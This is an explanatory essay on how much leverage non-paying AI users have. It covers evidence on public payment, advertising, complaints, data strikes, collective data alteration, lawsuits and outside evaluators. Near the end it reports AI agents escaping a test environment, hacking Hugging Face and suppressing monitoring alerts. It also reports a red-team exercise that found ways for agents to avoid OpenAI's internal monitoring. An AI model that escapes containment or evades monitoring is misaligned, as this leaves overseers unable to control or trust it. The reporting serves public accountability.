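Users who choose their own assistant can have influence without spending their own money, but only under some conditions. Suppose a government sets aside $240 a year for each of a million unemployed people to have an assistant. If each person picks an assistant and the government pays the company that makes it, that company loses $240 a year whenever someone switches to a rival. If the government instead signs a $240 million contract with one company, that company loses no revenue when a dissatisfied person stops using its assistant, and it spends less on computing.

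### Hospitals in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) treats hospital patients free of charge. Before 2006, patients usually had to go to a hospital that had a contract with their local health authority. In 2006, the government began requiring family doctors to offer patients a choice of at least four hospitals for planned operations. It had also been phasing in a fixed national price for each patient a hospital treated. A hospital could therefore earn more by attracting patients, but it couldn't attract them by cutting its price.

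The reform mattered most where patients had several hospitals nearby. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that heart attack patients' survival rate was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). Hospitals in competitive areas didn't spend detectably more than others. Patients also began shifting toward hospitals with shorter waits and better survival records.

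In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) found that after the reform, the 30-day death rate among heart attack patients fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster in areas where competition was one standard deviation higher. That is about three extra survivors per 1,000 patients after one year and six after two. Between 2002 and 2008, 13.82% of heart attack patients died within 30 days.

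Cooper and colleagues measured hospital quality by the survival of heart attack patients, even though people having heart attacks don't compare hospitals. They expected competition for planned operations to improve how managers ran the whole hospital. Death rates after planned operations can also be a misleading measure, since a good hospital may attract sicker patients.

Patients had help judging quality. Few people have the same operation twice, but a family doctor sends patients to hospitals every year and hears how they fared. In effect, the doctor is a repeat customer who can warn the next patient. The government also set up a website that listed hospitals' waiting times, infection rates and death rates.

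### Did competition really save lives?

Politicians used these findings to argue for more competition in the NHS, and other researchers attacked them. In *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*, Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011) argued that Cooper's study had found a statistical association but hadn't shown that patient choice caused the fall in deaths. They also questioned whether heart attack deaths were a good measure of quality and whether patients had changed hospitals, and they raised the possibility that the spread of a better treatment for blocked arteries explained the improvement.

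Bloom, Cooper and colleagues answered criticism of their hospital studies in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*. They pointed out that Cooper's study had adjusted for the new treatment and had measured competition in 13 ways with consistent results. Death rates also hadn't fallen faster in London or other urban areas in general, so the results didn't simply reflect better care in cities. About half of patients knew they had a choice, which the researchers thought was enough to influence hospitals. A hospital may also improve because it fears losing patients, even if few leave.

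These answers address several of the criticisms, but they don't show that competition improved the operations patients were choosing. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that hospitals that were good at emergency care weren't necessarily good at planned operations. They agreed that the reform had reduced heart attack deaths where hospitals had more rivals, but found that hip and knee replacements got worse.

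They measured quality by how many patients were readmitted as emergencies within 28 days. Before the reform, about 57 of every 1,000 hip patients were. The reform added about six more per 1,000 at a hospital with the average number of rivals than at one with none. For knee patients, it added about three per 1,000 to an initial 19. Waiting times also rose, and patients went home sooner.

Moscelli and colleagues found no effect on heart bypass operations, but Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, concluded that the reform had saved bypass patients' lives. Both could be right, because survival can rise when patients move to better hospitals, even if hospitals with many rivals improve no faster than others. The evidence that competition improved emergency care is fairly good, but for planned operations it is mixed.

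### When an extra patient loses money

Moscelli and colleagues think hip and knee replacements probably got worse because hospitals lost money on them. They estimated that the fixed price fell further below cost for these operations than for heart bypasses.

A hospital can lose money on an extra patient even if the price covers its average cost. Suppose the fixed price is £5,000 and the hospital's average cost per operation is £4,900. Its operating rooms are full, so it can treat another patient only by paying surgeons to work on weekends. That operation costs £5,600, so the hospital loses £600. Competition then encourages the hospital to lower its quality, because the more strongly patients respond to quality, the more unprofitable patients it can avoid by letting quality fall.

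Some US evidence fits this explanation. Cooper and colleagues describe a study by Gowrisankaran and Town, which found that more competition for Medicare patients in California was associated with more deaths. Gowrisankaran and Town suggested that Medicare was paying hospitals too little for treating heart attacks.

The amount paid per person also matters in nursing homes. In *Incentivizing Better Quality of Care*, Hackmann (2019) used data from Pennsylvania to model how homes choose their staffing. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for many residents. Hackmann estimated that homes would employ 8.7% more skilled nurses per resident if Medicaid paid 10% more, but that policies to increase competition would raise staffing only slightly. These are model predictions, and the number of nurses is only one part of good care.

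A small increase in payment can have a large effect because it can greatly increase the profit on each person. If a home receives $200 a day for a resident who costs it $180, it makes $20. Raising the payment by 10%, to $220, doubles that profit and therefore doubles what the home loses when a resident chooses another home.

Letting hospitals compete on price can have different effects from paying them a generous fixed price. During the 1990s the NHS let hospitals negotiate prices with the agencies that bought their care, and Bloom and colleagues cite research finding that this competition increased death rates. A likely reason is that the agencies could easily compare prices and waiting times but not the quality of treatment.

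### Colleges that students couldn't judge

US for-profit colleges received plenty of public money and students could choose among them, but many students benefited little. Federal grants and loans, which students can use at any eligible college, supplied about 70% of for-profit colleges' revenue on average. In *Gainfully Employed?*, Cellini and Turner (2016) used tax records to track more than 800,000 students who left for-profit certificate programs between 2006 and 2008.

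Cellini and Turner matched these students with similar ones at public colleges and compared their earnings before and after college. The for-profit students were 1.5 percentage points less likely to have a job, and those who had one earned 11% less. Including people without jobs, the difference was about $2,100 a year. The for-profit students' earnings gain over similar young people who didn't go to college was too small to distinguish from zero. Cellini and Turner estimated that the average student would lose about $1,200 over a lifetime after paying for their loans.

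The students left college around the start of a severe recession, and the researchers followed them for only five or six years, so other groups might have done better. The matching also couldn't account for every reason someone picks a for-profit college. But students had better options, since public colleges charged about a fifth as much for a two-year program.

College students have no close equivalent to an NHS patient's family doctor. Most people enroll in a certificate program once and learn what it is worth only when they look for work, after the college has their money. A college can therefore attract students with good marketing even if its courses don't help them. Investigators found unscrupulous recruiting at some colleges.

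Public aid may also have raised prices. Cellini and Turner cite evidence that for-profit colleges whose students could get federal aid charged more than those whose students couldn't, by roughly the average value of the aid. If a college responds to a $4,000 grant by charging $4,000 more, its students are no better off.

The Obama administration tried to make the government a more careful payer with rules that would have ended aid for programs whose graduates had to spend too much of their income on loan payments. In the first results, published in 2017, more than 800 programs failed the test, 98% of them at for-profit colleges. No individual student could have produced those figures before enrolling, but the government could because it had records of all the graduates' debts and earnings.

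### Advertising in AI assistants

Advertisers already pay for some people's AI. When OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it planned to show them to people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Users could avoid the ads by buying a more expensive plan, and free users could also turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI uses the topic of a conversation to choose ads but says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

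OpenAI reported on August 31, 2026 that these ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). This is still small compared with subscriptions. If OpenAI's 50 million subscribers paid an average of only $10 a month, that would be $6 billion a year.

Google shows ads alongside the AI answers in its search engine and uses both the question and the answer to choose them. Microsoft has ads designed for its Copilot assistant. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to decide which ads to show them across its apps. Anthropic had no ads as of March 2026, according to *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

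Advertising partly preserves users' influence, because a company can't sell the attention of someone who has left. But the advertiser wants the user to buy something, and an honest answer may be that the user doesn't need it. Even if ads never change the answers, they can make an assistant less useful. In a survey of 1,000 US users that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% said ads would make them less willing to let an assistant personalize its responses. Someone who hides a health problem from an assistant because of the ads will get worse medical advice.

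### Who gains when ads pay for AI?

Ji and colleagues model a company with no rivals that offers several plans, each with its own quality, number of ads and price. Users differ in how much they are willing to pay for quality, which the model represents as a number θ between 0 and 1. A user's benefit from a plan is

θ × q × (1 − δα) − price,

where q is the quality the company supplies, α is the intensity of ads from 0 to 1, and δ is the fraction of quality that users lose when α is 1. The company's ad revenue from that user is

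λqα + r(α − α²/2).

λ is how much more ads earn when the service is better, for example because a capable model understands what the user wants to buy. r is what ads earn regardless of quality. Supplying quality q costs the company q²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last.

Like the monopolist in Mussa and Rosen's model, the company can't tell buyers apart, so it has to stop people who would pay a lot from choosing a cheap plan. In a simpler example, a lawyer would pay up to $30 a month for an assistant without ads and values the $8 plan with ads at $20. The cheap plan is worth $12 more to the lawyer than it costs, so the company can charge at most $18 for the plan without ads. If the company adds more ads to the cheap plan and the lawyer then values it at $15, the company can charge the lawyer $23 for the plan without ads, $5 more than before.

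With one set of values from the paper (λ = 0.2, δ = 0.6 and r = 0.15), the company's most profitable choice has these effects compared with selling only subscriptions without ads:

| Users, from least to most willing to pay | What they get | Effect on them |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | As many ads as possible and no useful service | None |
| Next 42% | As many ads as possible and a useful service | Better off |
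| Next 18% | Some ads and lower quality than before | Worse off |
| Top 15% | The same service without ads as before | Worse off, because the price rises |

If the company sold only subscriptions, the lower half would get nothing useful. Ads make it profitable to serve half of those people. The user most willing to pay is charged about 5% more for the same service. So people with little money can gain from ads, partly at the expense of people with more.

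This depends on how much advertisers will pay. Ji and colleagues give every user the same λ and r, so at any given level of quality and ads, a person who can barely afford food brings in as much ad revenue as a rich one. Real advertisers usually pay more to reach people who can buy things, as Facebook's much higher revenue per user in rich countries suggests. If λ fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the share of users with no useful service would rise from 25% to about 44%. Ads are therefore a weaker substitute for user spending when people can't pay for anything than when they just don't want to pay for AI.

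Limiting ads doesn't necessarily help poorer users either. With another set of values, capping ads at 78% of the maximum gave users a total benefit of 0.049, compared with 0.032 without a cap and 0.042 with a complete ban. The moderate cap made the cheaper plans more useful without removing the ad revenue that funded them. But if some people already get no useful service, even a slight cap lowers users' total benefit, because it makes a few more people unprofitable to serve.

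The model leaves out competition, which could limit both the ads and the price increases. It also assumes users know how good each plan is. If they can't tell that an ad has influenced a recommendation, they may stay with an assistant that is worth less to them than they think.

### Which users see the ads?

Zhang and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether a company should show an ad each time someone without a subscription asks something. An ad earns money immediately but may make the person less likely to return. An answer without an ad earns nothing at first, but it can help persuade the person to stay and eventually subscribe. The company makes the most money by showing an ad only when

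ad revenue now ≥ future profit after an answer without an ad − future profit after an answer with one.

Say an ad would earn a company 3 cents, while leaving it out would make the user 0.1 percentage points more likely to subscribe. If a subscription is worth $50 in profit, that increase is worth 5 cents, so the company leaves out the ad. For an unemployed user who is unlikely ever to subscribe, leaving it out might increase the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, which is worth half a cent, so the company shows the ad. People with little money may therefore see more ads than others, even if they dislike them just as much.

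In the model, users see fewer ads if they react strongly to them or have good alternatives. The threat of leaving therefore works even for people who have never paid, but only if the company expects to earn something from them later. Zhang and colleagues represent competition as a better alternative for users and don't model how rivals would respond. If every rival also relied on ads, switching would give users less protection.

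In a simulation with 500 users over 20 periods, a company that always showed ads earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers. Dropping the ads later didn't fully reverse these losses. The results depend on how strongly the researchers assumed that ads drive people away. The main version also assumes that subscribers never cancel, whereas most new AI subscribers leave within a year. This assumption overstates the value of a future subscription and gives the company more reason to limit ads, although the researchers say that allowing cancellations doesn't change their main theoretical arguments.

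The company in this model also has to answer every question. If an answer costs 1 cent to produce, an ad earns half a cent, and the user will never subscribe, the company loses money with or without the ad. A real company could give that user a lower message limit or a smaller AI model. Someone with very little purchasing power may therefore get worse answers as well as more ads.

### When employers and governments choose

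A large organization can be a much tougher customer than the people who use the assistant it buys. A bank that pays $240 a year for each of its 50,000 employees could take $12 million a year to another company. It can also have engineers test several models before it signs a contract and make the AI company promise to fix faults by a certain date.

The bank has good reasons to want an accurate and secure assistant. If the assistant invents a clause in a loan agreement or leaks customers' records, the bank may lose money or end up in court. Its employees may even get a more honest assistant than they would have picked themselves, since people often prefer one that agrees with them.

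But an employer may also want an assistant that records how long each task takes or reports employees who complain about their manager. An employee who asks about unpaid overtime wants a clear answer, while the employer might prefer a vague one. The AI company has a commercial reason to side with the employer, because the employer can end the contract and the employee can't.

Employers have to consider what employees will tolerate, because replacing people who quit over an intrusive assistant costs money. That gives workers some indirect influence over the AI company, but this influence weakens if AI makes jobs scarce. Anyone who loses a job also loses the assistant that came with it, so employer-funded AI is poor protection against a fall in wages caused by AI.

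Governments' interests can conflict with users' in a similar way. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide 10,000 benefit claims worth $4,000 each, and the system wrongly approves 200 and wrongly denies 200. A new version would wrongly approve only 100 but wrongly deny 400. The agency would save $400,000 by approving fewer ineligible people and another $800,000 by denying 200 more eligible people. An agency that looked only at its budget would count both as improvements. Successful appeals would reduce the savings, but many people don't appeal.

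Officials may also care about the law and about treating people fairly, so an agency won't always choose the harsher system, but Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an agency can. The company that sells the system has little reason to object, because the people the system harms aren't the ones paying for it.

### Publicly funded AI credits

A government could give people credits to spend with any AI provider instead of choosing an assistant for them. This would be one way to act on Restrepo's suggestion to treat computing as a public resource. Credits would be less useful than a basic income of the same value to people who need money for food or rent. But because people could spend them only on AI, more of the money would go to AI companies, which would have more to lose if users switched providers.

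The credit would have to exceed the cost of good service. If a year of computing costs $180 per user, as in the earlier example, a company that receives a $160 credit loses $20 on each user. It would rather give them a worse model or let them leave, much as English hospitals may have done with hip patients. A $240 credit would give the company a reason to keep them, but would cost the government $24 billion a year for 100 million people.

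If a chip shortage let businesses outbid users for computing, the government would have to raise the credit or pay in advance for enough computing that companies could serve more users.

Users would also need a way to judge the assistants. Otherwise credits could reward flattery and marketing, much as student aid rewarded some colleges for recruiting. The government could publish test results, including results for faults that users seldom notice, as the NHS did for hospitals. People could also get advice from someone who sees many users' results, such as a librarian or a consumer group, as patients do from family doctors. Assistants that fail basic tests of honesty could lose eligibility for credits.

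Credits could also raise prices. If a $20 subscription goes up to $30 when the government introduces a $10 credit, users still pay $20 and the company keeps the credit. AI subscribers are very sensitive to price, so a rival that stayed at $20 could win many of them. But if the credit covered the full price, users would have no reason to pick the cheaper company. The government could either fix the price, leaving companies to compete on quality, or let users keep part of what they save by choosing a cheaper company.

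People who don't pay the bill may also forget that they can switch. Many subscribers keep paying for services they no longer want, and they would have even less reason to check on a service that costs them nothing. A government could ask people to choose again each year, and it could stop paying for accounts that nobody uses.

Credits would also give power to whoever decides where people can spend them. An assistant that helps people appeal against wrongly denied benefits would cost the government money, and officials could find a reason to remove it from the approved list. That would be harder if an independent body chose the assistants using published standards. Employers could also offer credits by approving several assistants and paying for the one each employee chose, but they would have a similar reason to leave out any that gave good advice about unpaid overtime.

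## What influence would users keep without spending?

People with no money and nobody to pay for them could still complain about an AI system, withhold their data, vote, and go to court. Two large experiments at health clinics in Uganda tested how much complaining can achieve when patients don't pay.

### Complaints at free clinics

Uganda's government clinics are supposed to treat people for free, but staff are often absent and medicines run out. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) tested whether organized villagers could improve the clinics. The study covered 50 clinics and about 5,000 nearby households. At a randomly chosen half of the clinics, local organizations held meetings and gave villagers a report card comparing their clinic with others and with national standards. Villagers and staff then agreed on a plan to fix the problems, and the organizations returned six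 months later to check progress.

After a year, staff at these clinics were absent less often, patients waited less, and more people came for treatment. Deaths among children under five were 33% lower than around the other clinics, which is as large an effect as some of the best health programs have had.

Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2016), in *Power to the people?*, reanalyzed the data and got the same results. But some of the organizations that ran the meetings had worked in the area before the experiment. When the researchers accounted for this, the estimated fall in child deaths became smaller and less certain. The evidence that staff had changed their behavior held up better.

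A later trial copied the program as closely as possible on a larger scale. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, followed 7,288 households around 187 clinics. After 20 months, care had improved slightly. For example, clinics in the program were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs, and patients were 2.3 points more likely to say someone had clearly explained their diagnosis. But villagers didn't monitor staff or use the clinics any more than before, and child deaths didn't fall.

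One likely reason for the difference is that Uganda had become healthier. When the first experiment began, 117 of every 1,000 children died before age five, compared with 59 when the second began. Raffler and colleagues did find a fall in deaths around the clinics where child mortality had been highest. This suggests the program saves more lives where more children are dying, but it doesn't explain why villagers in the second trial put no extra pressure on staff.

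The villagers had little power to punish anyone. They also couldn't easily tell whether a clinic had run out of medicine because its staff were careless or because the government hadn't sent any. Fewer than 20% of households in the program's villages had heard of the meetings. The clinics in the 2009 experiment were free too, so the lack of payment can't explain why the results differed. But this kind of pressure seems hard to reproduce. Raffler and colleagues compared six trials of similar programs, and of the five that measured citizen pressure, only the 2009 experiment found that it increased.

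Information helps villagers choose what to complain about. J-PAL's *The power of information in community monitoring* (2015) describes follow-up work in Uganda by Björkman, Svensson and a colleague. Villagers who learned how their clinic was performing concentrated on problems they could address locally, such as absent staff and long waits, while those without this information concentrated on problems that only higher authorities or charities could fix. But the information given to villagers in the larger trial didn't lead them to put more pressure on staff.

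The staff in that trial may have cared more about their superiors. Local health officials, who can discipline staff, attended some of the meetings, and care improved nearly twice as much where they did. The researchers didn't choose at random which meetings officials attended, so those clinics may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that people who can't punish bad service themselves may do better if they complain in front of someone who can.

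### Data strikes

People who don't pay for AI still give companies their attention, ratings and conversations. Advertisers will pay less for the attention of someone who can't buy anything, but ratings and conversations can help train a model whether or not the user has money.

Users could try to gain leverage through a data strike, in which they keep using a service but stop providing data, for example by deleting their history and refusing to rate anything. This is easier for poor people than a boycott because they don't have to give up the service or pay for a replacement.

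*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes against a system that learned from users' ratings to recommend films. The researchers measured how often it recommended films that people had rated highly, using one dataset of about a million ratings and another 20 times larger. The table shows what happened when 30% of users joined a strike.

| Measure | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
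|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | 1,800 | 41,400 |
| Loss of the benefit from personalization, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Loss for users who didn't strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

Personalization had improved the recommendations only a little, so these are large fractions of a small benefit. With the smaller dataset, the strike reduced the share of successful recommendations from 77.4% to 76.7%. A boycott by the same number of people reduced it to 53.9%, mainly because the people who left no longer received any recommendations. Vincent and colleagues point out that even small improvements in recommendations can be worth a lot to a company like Netflix.

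With the larger dataset, the strike mostly hurt the strikers, who no longer got personal recommendations. Other users were barely affected, because the remaining data came from plenty of people with similar tastes. The largest AI companies have data from so many people that a strike against them would probably look more like this case.

A strike also does the most harm to people who resemble the strikers. When half of the women in the simulation went on strike, recommendations for the other women worsened about four times as much as recommendations for men. Similarly, if speakers of a small language refused to rate an assistant's answers, the assistant might get worse in that language and stay the same in English. That would put pressure on the company only if it cared about serving those speakers.

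Getting enough users to take part is another problem. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* calculated that 30% of Netflix's subscribers was about 55 million people. Vincent and colleagues considered 30% realistic because surveys in Europe and the US had found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a company or deliberately bought from one they agreed with. But those consumers acted for many different causes, and getting as many people to join a single strike would be much harder.

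Even a successful data strike depends partly on somebody's spending. It makes the product worse, but the company loses money only if paying customers or advertisers then leave. If a company sold mainly to governments and factories that didn't need a model to be pleasant to talk to, it might not mind losing the data that made its model pleasant.

### Changing a model with less than 1% of users

A much smaller group may be able to influence a model by changing its data instead of withholding it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that agree to alter their data in the same way. For example, freelancers who want a job site's model to recognize them as skilled programmers could all add the same unusual symbol to their résumés and list programming as a skill. The model would learn to connect the symbol with programming, and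 then label anyone who uses it as a programmer.

If the model learns perfectly from its data, the group's success rate is at least

1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ.

Here α is the fraction of people in the group, and ξ is the fraction of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol. Δ measures how strongly those ordinary résumés point to a different label, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

Suppose a site has 100,000 résumés, one in 1,000 ordinary résumés contains the symbol, and Δ is 1. If 1,000 people join, α is 1% and the group succeeds at least 90% of the time. About 99 other résumés contain the symbol, so the group outnumbers them about ten to one. If only 100 people join, the guaranteed success rate is close to zero. Hardt and colleagues call the smallest group that can reach a given success rate the critical mass.

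They tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing site, using a language model that tagged each résumé with computing skills. Fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for nearly perfect success when people could change both the text and the skill labels, and a few hundred were enough when they could change only the text. Better-trained models were easier to influence because they learned the connection between the altered text and the labels better.

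This works because the symbol is rare. Users who want an assistant to stop flattering people are trying to change how it behaves in ordinary conversations, which already fill the training data. If the pattern they wanted to change appeared in half of the ordinary data and Δ was still 1, the formula would require about 83% of users to join to guarantee a 90% success rate. A smaller group might still succeed, and an assistant is much more complicated than a résumé tagger, but a few hundred people probably couldn't make an assistant honest this way.

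People also make mistakes and disagree about what they want. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that such mistakes, especially in the labels, can weaken a group's influence, so organizers may do better with a small, well-coordinated group than a large, careless one. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that real movements usually consist of several groups with different sizes and strategies, while most of the theory assumes only one. Many people may also leave the work to others, which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists among the usual obstacles to collective action.

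The company can also fight back. Altering data in this way is technically similar to an attack on the model, so a company that removes suspicious data to stop criminals may remove the protesters' data too.

### Would synthetic data replace users?

AI companies can also train models on synthetic data, which other models generate. This reduces users' leverage most where a computer can check the results. For example, without any help from users, a company can have a model write and attempt a million programming problems, then keep only the solutions that pass tests.

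Synthetic data can't fully replace information about people. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models get worse when each generation learns mainly from the previous one's output, losing rare patterns first. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that companies can avoid this by adding synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it. Since a company can keep using the human data it already has, a strike would mostly limit what the model could learn about new events, slang and problems.

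If millions of users refuse to rate answers, a company can pay a few thousand people to do it. Those people might even be better raters, since the company could give them time to check facts. The remaining leverage would mostly belong to people with knowledge the company couldn't easily buy or generate, such as nurses who know which of an assistant's suggestions work on a ward. An unemployed person's experience of a local welfare office is also hard to replace, but a company that earns nothing from serving unemployed people might not want it.

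### Suing an AI company

A court can make a company consider people who don't spend anything. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable."

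Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports since the attack. At least eight other states were already suing the company, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice.

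The state can bring this case whether or not it buys anything from OpenAI. It can also act for people who have never used ChatGPT. Market discipline barely protects them, even when users are rich.

The threat of a lawsuit adds another term to the earlier condition for when a company leaves its service alone:

p × s × m × T + q × F > g,

where q is the chance that the company loses in court and F is what losing would cost it per user. If users bring in no profit, m is zero and only q × F remains. Suppose the company gains $20 per user by behaving badly and has a 25% chance of losing. The cost of losing then has to exceed $80 per user. If the court only made the company return the $20, bad behavior would still pay, because the company would expect to keep the money three times out of four. A court order that ends the practice can help by cutting off future gains.

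California's suit can't compel OpenAI to do anything until a court rules on it. Such cases can take years, as Robodebt's victims found. A lawsuit also needs a legal wrong. A company may break the law by deceiving people, but probably not by failing to improve its answers about welfare rules.

### What outside evaluators can see

The state also needs evidence of what happened. Boone quotes Bonta's complaint that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations." Users can't supply much of the missing evidence, since they see an assistant's answers but not how its maker trains and monitors it.

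Outside evaluators can see more than users can. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organizations let them publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

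This access has already revealed a problem that no customer could have found. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored the AI agents working inside the company. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

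But evaluators can't order a company to change, and they have access because the company agreed to it. A company that stopped caring about its public reputation could offer less access when the agreements ended. Evaluators also concentrate on dangerous behavior, so they might not notice if an assistant's advice to poor people slowly got worse.

Evaluators and courts could each make up for part of what the other lacks, since an evaluator's report can give a state evidence for a lawsuit and a court can impose a penalty. But if companies expect prosecutors to use what they publish, they may publish less, unless the law requires them to disclose it. Bonta's complaint, for example, relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

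### Do governments listen to people who pay no tax?

Lawsuits and disclosure laws depend on governments that care about ordinary people. Governments currently need those people's work and taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, politicians might find it easier to ignore everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also raise this possibility.

Political scientists have had a similar argument about oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. Ross suggested several reasons. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can also buy support with public spending or pay for a larger security force. And oil can make a country rich without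 moving people into education and work that tend to help them organize.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that comparisons between countries can't establish that oil makes countries less democratic. Suppose one country has been a dictatorship since 1900 and finds oil in 1940, while its neighbor is a democracy without oil. Comparing them in 1980 makes oil look like the cause of a dictatorship that began 40 years before the oil was found. They instead followed countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that countries didn't generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested the opposite. They also compared oil producers with similar countries that lacked oil, to check whether oil had kept the producers from becoming democratic.

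Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that looking at the whole period obscures a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. They found that after governments took control of their oil industries, dictatorships with oil were less likely to become democracies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends heavily on who collects the money.

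The comparison between oil and AI is uncertain because AI profits go first to private companies, and a government has to tax them. Those companies could bargain over the taxes or move some of their business abroad, whereas an oil field can't be moved. So politicians might become more dependent on a few companies rather than independent of everyone. This could be just as bad for ordinary users, especially if the companies wanted weaker consumer protection in return.

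The oil research is also more worrying for people in dictatorships than for people in established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people in many democracies pay less tax than workers do but have a lot of political influence, because they vote. People who lose their jobs to AI would also keep the right to vote.

AI could be more dangerous than oil in one respect, though. A ruler with oil money still needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. AI might eventually do much of their work. Neither side of the oil debate could test what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes or cooperation.

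### Would developers behave well anyway?

AI companies might treat people well because their managers and staff want to. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to consider the public as well as shareholders' profits. But directors have a lot of freedom in how they balance the two, and only shareholders, not users, can sue to enforce this duty.

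Good intentions can have a large effect on a company's behavior when behaving well costs little. In the earlier example of very cheap AI, a company had no commercial reason to pay for a repair that only its individual users needed. It could still pay for the repair because its managers thought it was right, if it made good profits from its other buyers. Refusing a large buyer who wanted slanted answers could cost far more. Fierce competition would also make generosity harder, since a company with no spare profit can't pay for anything its rivals skip.

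Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company will sometimes risk business for its principles. But one company's principles may achieve little, since OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead. Anthropic also gained subscribers during the boycott that followed, so the dispute doesn't show how a company behaves when customers offer no reward.

Employees can push a company to follow its stated values when managers would prefer not to. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh et al., 2022) describes collective action by tech workers as a force that can oppose companies' drive for growth and profit. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

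Staff don't always use their power for safety, either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The employees were opposing a board that was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of shares.

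Employees have this power because they are hard to replace. If AI took over most of the research at AI companies, employees' threats to leave would lose force for the same reason other workers' threats would. This could happen while the companies were still making record profits. Staff who wanted to protect users would have to get lasting commitments while the companies still needed them. For example, they could press for contracts that guarantee evaluators' access for many years, or for tools that let users take their records to a rival. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) suggests that staff could also design systems that make it easier for users to act together, but notes that researchers have done little work on this.
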